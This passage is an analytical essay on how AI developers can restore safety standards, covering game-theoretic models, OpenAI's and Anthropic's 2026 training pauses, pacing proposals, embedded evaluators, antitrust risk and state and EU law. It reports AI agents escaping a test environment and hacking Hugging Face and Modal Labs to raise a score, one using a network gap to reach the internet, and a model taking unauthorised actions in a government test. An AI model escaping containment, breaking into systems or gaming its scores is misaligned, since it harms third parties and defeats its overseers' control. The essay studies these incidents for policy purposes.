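The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) studies choices between two options in which each person cares what everyone else picks. It opens with *Newsweek*'s comments after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit on the head with a stick. The magazine explained that players would not adopt helmets individually. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared their opponents' ridicule. In the economist Paul Ormerod's retelling, one player explains that he doesn't wear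 a helmet "because the other guys don't". *Newsweek* expected helmets to spread only through fear of injuries like Green's or through a rule.

These reasons put players in different games. Ridicule stops once everybody wears a helmet, so a player who fears it is in an assurance game. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down would want to take his off even if every opponent wore one, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma. Both could sensibly vote for a rule requiring helmets. According to an essay in the Taipei Times (2005), players invariably skated without helmets when free to choose, but almost always favoured such a rule in secret ballots.

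"Invariably" is too strong, because most National Hockey League players already wore helmets by 1979, when the league made them compulsory. The rule applied to players who signed their first professional contracts from June of that year. Established players could sign a waiver and keep playing without a helmet. The last player without one, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

Helmets spread widely without a rule, and the league then slowly completed the change. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI developers can restore lost standards by example. But a helmet protects its wearer and is visible to everyone in the arena, while a misuse filter mostly protects strangers and is hard for outsiders to evaluate. Even with those advantages, the change to helmets took 28 years, from Green's injury to MacTavish's retirement.

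By exempting only established players, the waiver spared the league a fight with its stars and still guaranteed that every player would eventually wear a helmet. California's AI law instead puts heavier duties on large developers, so it would not by itself stop a small newcomer from lowering the standard.

### Why the way back is harder

In an assurance game with six developers instead of two and the same scores at the extremes, a strict firm gets 1 + 3*x* and a loose firm gets 2 + *x*, where *x* is the share of the firm's five rivals that are strict. If all six start out loose, the first firm to tighten loses 1 by doing so, the second loses 0.6 and the third loses 0.2. The fourth gains 0.2, and the last two gain more. Three firms therefore have to act against their immediate interest before the rest will follow willingly.

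The payoffs are the same when the standard falls. If all six firms are strict, the first three to loosen also lose 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the fourth gains. But firms can start lowering the standard without planning to, because they are new and never had the safeguard, are short of cash, or overestimate how careless their rivals are. To raise it again, three firms have to accept a loss on purpose and at about the same time.

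In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains 1 by loosening its safeguards whatever the others do, so no firm has to accept a loss to start the decline. Schelling asked how large a group must be before its members do better by all staying strict than they would if every firm were loose. With six developers, and a loose firm getting 2 + 3*x*, where *x* is the share of the other firms that are strict, the answer is three. Three strict firms get 2.2 each, compared with 2 if everyone is loose. But the three loose firms get 3.8 each, and any strict firm could raise its own score to 3.2 by loosening. A small group of careful developers can therefore be worth forming and still break up unless something keeps its members from leaving.

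A period of looseness also changes the scores. Customers build their work around a product that no longer interrupts them, and the firm hires staff and signs leases relying on their payments. It then has more to lose by restoring the safeguard, even though the safeguard costs no more to run than before. Suppose that, after two years, a firm that tightens alone gets 0 instead of 1. In the assurance game with two developers, it now needs to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will tighten too, up from half. A penalty would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make strictness the best choice whatever the rival does.

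Rivals can notice a loosened safeguard more easily than a restored one. Customers who are refused an answer soon discover which product will give them one, and the company that sells it may well advertise the fact. Customers don't see extra monitoring inside a research cluster. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total computing that work represents. The monitoring would use about 2% of the total if that share were a tenth and about 10% if it were half, so a competitor could not tell how much OpenAI had given up.

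Poor visibility also weakens repeated play, because a firm can cheat for longer before anyone responds. If a breach in the prisoner's dilemma stays hidden for four rounds, the cheat collects the extra 1 four times. The later losses then deter it only if it values each round at 76% or more of the one before, up from a third. (In general *w* multiplied by itself once for each hidden round must still come to at least 1/3.)

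### What the race models add

The two games leave out the possibility that one developer is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, assuming that this AI will transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing.

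A team that wins safely scores 1. A team that loses to a safe winner scores 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for the other team to win as to win itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its closest rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*, which is also roughly what the rival can then expect to score. If a rival with enmity *e* lets the leader win, it can expect to score (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than *g*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g*/*e* is greater than 1.

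With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and disaster follows 80% of the time. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. A developer can therefore be strict alone, but the size of its lead and the enmity between it and its rivals limit how strict it can be.

The leading team's average lead shrinks as more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

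Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A leader may have no reason to cut its precautions until it learns that a rival is close behind. Visibility helps in the repeated game because developers can see one another's safeguards and reward care. If they can see only how close the race is, fear of losing may make them careless. The 2026 pacing proposals would have companies disclose measures of capability, so the proposals also need good information about safeguards.

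The result depends heavily on the assumption of one race with one prize. According to the reference entry *AI race*, the model covers any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing its precautions. At present, several companies sell similar AI systems and replace them every few months, which looks more like a repeated game. The race model will fit better if developers start to believe that one of them is about to take a permanent lead, for example by automating its own research. The laboratory experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives the race model some support, since players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often.

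Askell, Brundage and Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat this as a collective action problem and name five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. Each factor matches a number in the two games.

| Factor | What it means | Effect in the games |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that others will be strict | Raises *p* |
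| Shared upside | More to gain if all are strict | Raises the 4 |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by being strict alone | Raises the 1 |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by undercutting a strict rival | Lowers the 3 or the 5 |
| Shared downside | More to lose if all are loose | Lowers the 2 |

Small changes in payoffs can matter a good deal in the assurance game. If developers come to expect a public backlash against careless companies, and the value of both being loose falls from 2 to 1.5, a firm should be strict when it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will be. A serious accident could create that expectation without any new rule. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, lowering the value of both being loose does not help unless it falls below 1, and even then a firm facing a strict rival would still want to be loose.

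### When acting alone works

A developer can restore a safeguard alone if being strict is its best choice even when its rival is loose. In both games, being strict against a loose rival yields 1 less than being loose, but this gap can close in several ways.

One developer may be able to restore a safeguard alone if the safeguard imposes little burden. For example, a rule that staff must stop a training run when they cannot explain an alarm imposes almost no burden on a day without alarms. But competition is least likely to remove such safeguards, so this condition helps least where a baseline reset has done the most damage.

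A developer with a clear lead can restore a safeguard alone. If it is six months ahead, it can take four months to rebuild the safeguard and still be in front, as the race model implies. Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor is close relies on the same reasoning. But a developer can use its lead this way only once, unless it can win the lead back.

Customers or insurers may pay for safety. If an insurer cuts a developer's annual premium by $20 million for a filter that costs $15 million, the developer gains by installing it, whatever its rivals do. But the insurer must be able to check that the filter works. Customers are less likely to pay for a safeguard, because most cannot test it and many would never benefit from it personally.

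Liability makes a developer count other people's losses as its own. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that its model will cause $5 billion of damage, and a $20 million filter would halve that chance. The filter prevents $25 million of expected damage, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would buy the filter. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, the filter would save the developer only $5 million, and the developer would not buy it. Liability is also weakest for the worst disasters, such as a pandemic, because the damages would bankrupt the company before it could pay them in full.

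Last, the risk may fall on the developer itself. A model that escapes its test environment can damage the developer's computers, steal its secrets or ruin its reputation before it harms anyone else. So even a company that doesn't care about outsiders or trust its competitors has a reason to protect itself.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI tightened its safeguards alone twice within two months, so its pauses are a good test of these conditions. Its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining workloads one at a time.

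The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI disclosed in August was narrower, and smaller training runs continued. Altman wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. On 20 September, an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for other gaps by attacking it. The pause ended on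 1 October, and OpenAI has since kept its frontier training off the live internet.

Both pauses set OpenAI back. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifices sound large, and it has not put a figure on them. The pauses were also short, one lasting two weeks and the other eleven days. The company is paying for the extra monitoring itself, although it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

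OpenAI only partly met the condition of having a clear lead. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) credited Astra with helping to secure the company's place at the front of the race, but Anthropic was close. Still, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra that autumn was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away can afford to delay its next model by a few weeks. Altman had said in August that the pause would affect later releases and that new models would still ship soon.

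Some evidence suggests that customers and investors rewarded caution. Semafor argued that "Safety is the product", because OpenAI would not last long if its products were unreliable. Altman said the tradeoff was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). With a stock market listing ahead, that confidence had financial value. But nobody has shown that customers chose OpenAI because of the pauses, and there is no public sign that an insurer asked for them.

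Liability may have played a part, since a company whose software breaks into other firms' computers has obvious reasons to worry about lawsuits. But OpenAI did not cite liability, and the pauses would make sense without it.

Risk to the developer itself is the condition that fits best, because the danger came from OpenAI's own models running on its own machines. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Once OpenAI learned what the model could do, it had good reason to add monitoring even if no competitor did.

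OpenAI had never applied its monitoring to all of the work that turned out to need it. It had not dropped the monitoring to keep up with a competitor, so the pauses show a developer raising its standard alone after a mistake, but not undoing a baseline reset. A closer test would be a developer that loosened a hacking filter to match a rival, then restored it and kept it while customers left. No frontier developer appears to have done that.

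Anthropic's conduct over the same summer fits the same explanation. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Both incidents dated from July and gave Anthropic reason enough to pause without following OpenAI, although it disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI had announced its own. Anthropic's pause may have been under way in August, when the company argued publicly that it did not need to slow down. If so, OpenAI could not have known that its closest rival was being just as careful, and a developer in the assurance game needs to know that.

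The petition's signatories had written that no company could ease off alone. Two companies then did so for several weeks, so the claim was too strong for short pauses, at least after a frightening accident. It may still be right about longer ones. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step, but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

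## Attempts to restore standards by agreement or law

In the second half of 2026, the leading developers tried to arrange a joint slowdown that outsiders could check, as Adler had asked. They gave some outside evaluators access but announced no common limit on their speed. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for a law that would impose one.

### From a conditional offer to a proposed law

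Anthropic had made its offer by June, in an essay about AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's expectation that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each to confirm that the others had stopped. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. None of these arrangements existed, so the offer did not yet oblige Anthropic to do anything.

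In July 2026, at least 1,200 employees published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that blamed competitive pressure for the industry's speed. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The employees probably had more influence than the earlier signatories, because the companies depended on their work.

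Dario Amodei took up their phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had earlier written that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He wrote that he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two would now be worth having.

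His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
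3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The replies came the same day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, though Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nobody had promised to slow training or releases by any stated amount.

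On 14 September, President Trump called the premise of the proposal a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026) in the newsletter post *Dario Is Right*. But on 29 September the White House brought the companies together, and six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

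OpenAI announced its first outside assessments on 16 November, and two weeks later Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI is used to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Anthropic began to follow parts of this itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, which gives a rough idea of how much caution it thinks it can exercise alone.

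| Who | Promise | Done by early December | Depended on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow down if others verifiably do | Delayed its next model by six weeks, without waiting for a joint slowdown | Yes |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators had begun work | No |
| OpenAI | The same access for evaluators | Four limited assessments agreed | No, though Anthropic went first |
| Six companies | Controls, audits and board oversight | OpenAI counts its assessments towards this | No, but the White House brokered it |
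| Anthropic | A wait before a new model improves the next | 14 days | 60 to 90 days would need a law |

### How OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer

Compared with most of the earlier record, Altman's promise is better evidence of one developer following another to a higher standard. Anthropic acted first, OpenAI said it would do the same, and Altman credited Amodei by name. OpenAI then provided narrower access than he had promised.

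OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

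*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals limit its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These protections should at least let readers of the final report see where the gaps are.

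The assessors still have much less freedom than an employee. If somebody at OpenAI whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. Access to staff matters because staff can point to problems that an outsider would not think to look for. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that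 it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, so the company might have hired assessors after signing the accord even if Anthropic had never offered to. However, Altman had committed OpenAI more than two weeks before the accord existed.

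For a joint slowdown, the length and scope of the assessments matter as much as the access. METR will study one training run, so it cannot rule out that OpenAI is conducting a faster one elsewhere. Transluce's assessment will last only six weeks. Amodei asked for "ongoing" access because a rival needs to know whether a company is keeping its promise now, not just whether it did so in the past.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

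Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make any agreement that restrains trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks like a classic example. Courts judge most agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing the justification, including agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output.

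Suppose four companies each sell a chatbot for $20 a month and release a better model every four months. If they agree to wait eight months between releases, a customer still pays $480 over two years but gets three improvements instead of six. The companies save money without losing customers to one another, so a cartel could want the same arrangement for reasons unrelated to safety.

Felstead examines how the legal risk varies with the design of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and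 triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact between the companies carries the greatest risk.

For a pause to work, companies in a prisoner's dilemma need commitments, checks and a penalty for cheating, but a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed.

A court might also refuse to consider safety as a defence. An association of American engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to pauses triggered by an independent test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's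 lawyers also have to think about years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

An agreement about safeguards probably carries less legal risk than one about speed. If three companies agreed to run the same filter against biological weapons, each could still improve and sell its models as fast as it liked, so a court would have less reason to treat the agreement as a limit on output. Restoring a standard that one developer has lowered often requires only this kind of agreement. The legal risk is greatest for promises to pause and for safeguards that delay a release, such as longer testing.

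### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google six days after Amodei's first essay. Their complaint, filed in federal court in northern California on 18 September, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages, an order stopping the conduct and a jury trial. They do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns.

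The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the agreement. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and Altman's reply was the acceptance. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some conversations between rivals would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. Stan reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

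The public replies alone make a weak case for the plaintiffs. Altman agreed with an opinion and promised to let evaluators in, and neither limits any company's output. Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some training that summer, but each company's own accidents could explain its pause. Lehane's remark could matter more. The plaintiffs would gain a great deal if the companies compared release dates in those weeks, but little if they compared methods for containing agents.

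The case is at an early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether it can proceed. It could discourage cooperation long before any verdict, since a cautious lawyer may now advise executives not to praise a rival's proposal in public. The complaint is based on promises that other companies can see and match, which are one of the easiest ways for careful companies to build trust.

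The plaintiffs do not object to the companies instead asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.

### "Moat-digging" and the lawful routes

The Trump administration suspected that the companies wanted an exemption to protect their lead from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for a narrow one. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone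 should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

The suspicion is reasonable when an exemption is combined with regulation. An exemption alone would not protect the leading companies, because companies outside the pact could catch up. Regulation alone can favour big companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and audits, but they would still have to compete with one another. With both, the leaders could agree to slow down while the rules held back the companies behind them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers, as California has done, and by limiting the exemption to named subjects such as test results and incidents.

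In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Some strong critics of the exemption therefore do not object to rivals discussing safety.

Without an exemption, companies can lawfully slow down on their own, contract separately with an evaluator, or lobby together for a law. Felstead also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors and could use it to do so. But their guidance would not stop private parties or state attorneys general from suing.

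A statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered developers to stop work at a particular capability threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. In June, Felstead thought no such law was imminent.

Companies in the European Union cannot apply for an equivalent waiver. Constantin explains that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that it has since created only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability. Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the general exception in EU competition law. They would have to argue that a slowdown promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The same law lists limits on technical development among the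 practices it forbids. A company can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but the answer does not bind a court.

### Who should set the pace?

Some critics think the companies should not be deciding this. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but his *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company in first place can gain from a rule that slows everyone equally. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes it attractive to Anthropic but gives competitors a reason to be wary.

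Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's worry led him to ask the whole industry to slow down, but not to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them severely. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a critical report, but the company then decides what to do.

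That criticism applies better to Amodei's first step than to his whole plan, since he had asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic. He goes further in his second essay, arguing that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses these passages. A company interested only in protecting itself from competition would more likely have asked for one national rule and immunity from liability. The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

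Amodei still believes that setting an example works. When new recruits say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for employees can raise standards without any agreement. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method should work best for practices that employees can see and care about, such as a safety team's share of computing power, and less well for a filter that annoys customers.

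### How law can set a floor

A legal minimum limits the argument from marginal risk, because rivals must meet it too. Suppose, as before, that attackers use whichever of two equally capable models gives them more help, and that the law requires each developer to block at least 80% of dangerous requests. Developer A can no longer legally relax its safeguards to block only 20%, so if both developers comply, the total risk cannot rise above 0.2, and developer B cannot point to a rival model that poses a risk of 0.8. If A breaks the law, B still has to obey it. However, the law allows B to lower its own safeguards from 90% to 80%, so developers may all settle at the minimum.

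The law's wording matters as much as the number it sets. If both models became twice as capable, blocking 80% would let through 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the risk could double without anyone breaking the law. A limit on the amount of help that gets through would prevent this. To stay at 0.2, the developer of a model twice as capable would have to block 90%.

California's SB 53 has a useful provision of this kind. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore use the exclusion if its model repeats a textbook, but not if it only repeats what DeepSeek's model provides. OpenAI's test for net new dangers makes a similar exclusion.

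California's SB 53 does not specify how strong a safeguard must be, and it leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a minimum standard. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

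A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits not to proceed with a model unless it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for that judgement, but the EU's AI Office can question them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act still binds companies that do not sign, so they must show in some other way that they meet its requirements.

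| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a framework | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record how and why it changed, and send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Limit on releasing a model | None beyond the company's own framework | None beyond the company's own framework | The company must find the risk acceptable by its own criteria |
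| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

A penalty deters a company from weakening its safeguards only if it exceeds what the company would gain by doing so. If a filter costs a developer $20 million of business a year and California can fine it $1 million for dropping the filter in breach of its own framework, the fine will not deter it even if the attorney general is certain to notice, though the bad publicity might. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million, which would outweigh the same $20 million even if the chance of punishment were only one in 20.

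### Comparisons with other models under the Code

The Code lets a developer consider other companies' models, but it does not count a rival's carelessness in the developer's favor. A developer may gather evidence about a risk from market analyses, including analyses of what other models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* probably takes its reference to "market analyses" from this provision.

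A developer may also do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model. That other model must either have passed the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about how that model was built and protected, and have no good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Few companies know that much about a rival's system, so in practice developers will mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones.

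The Code's exception is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's competitor clause, because it requires a model whose risks are acceptable, while OpenAI's clause applies when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. A developer could still lower the standard slightly through a chain of comparisons, with each model slightly worse than the last but within the margin of error. The Code also does not expressly stop a company from defining its risk tiers by what is publicly available, as OpenAI does in its lowest tier for hacking.

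The Code is stricter than California's SB 53 about where the standard comes from. SB 53 refers developers to industry consensus, which can weaken. The Code expects a framework to be state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research and governance that goes beyond best practice. One careful company or good academic laboratory can therefore keep the standard high even while everyone else weakens their safeguards.

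### Does the law bind a company with a competitor clause?

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework cannot stop it from using an exception written into that framework. If OpenAI's competitor clause were in the framework that California enforces under SB 53, and a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards and still comply with the law.

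The law would nevertheless give the clause's conditions some force. OpenAI would break the law if it relaxed its safeguards without rigorously confirming what the rival had done, or if its safeguards fell below the rival's level. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, so an unfounded claim that OpenAI's safeguards were still more protective could be a separate violation. The attorney general would have more trouble enforcing the condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, because a company could defend almost any honest judgement about what that word means.

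In practice, OpenAI kept the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework, outside the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Anthropic did much the same in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Each company has given the state one document to enforce and kept its most ambitious promises in another. OpenAI can use the clause to abandon any promise that goes beyond the legal document, but not to fall below what that document requires. For the same reason, SB 53 probably does not require Anthropic to keep its promise to match careful rivals.

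Either company can also rewrite the legal document. California does not restrict the reasons for a change, so a company could say that its competitor did it first, but it would have to say so publicly. In Europe, the AI Office would see the change within days and could ask whether the new version still met the Code.

Congress could pass a short provision barring companies from weakening a required safeguard because of a rival's conduct. Without one, even a stricter framework law would enforce whatever exceptions the companies had written into their frameworks.

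### Companies and models beyond reach

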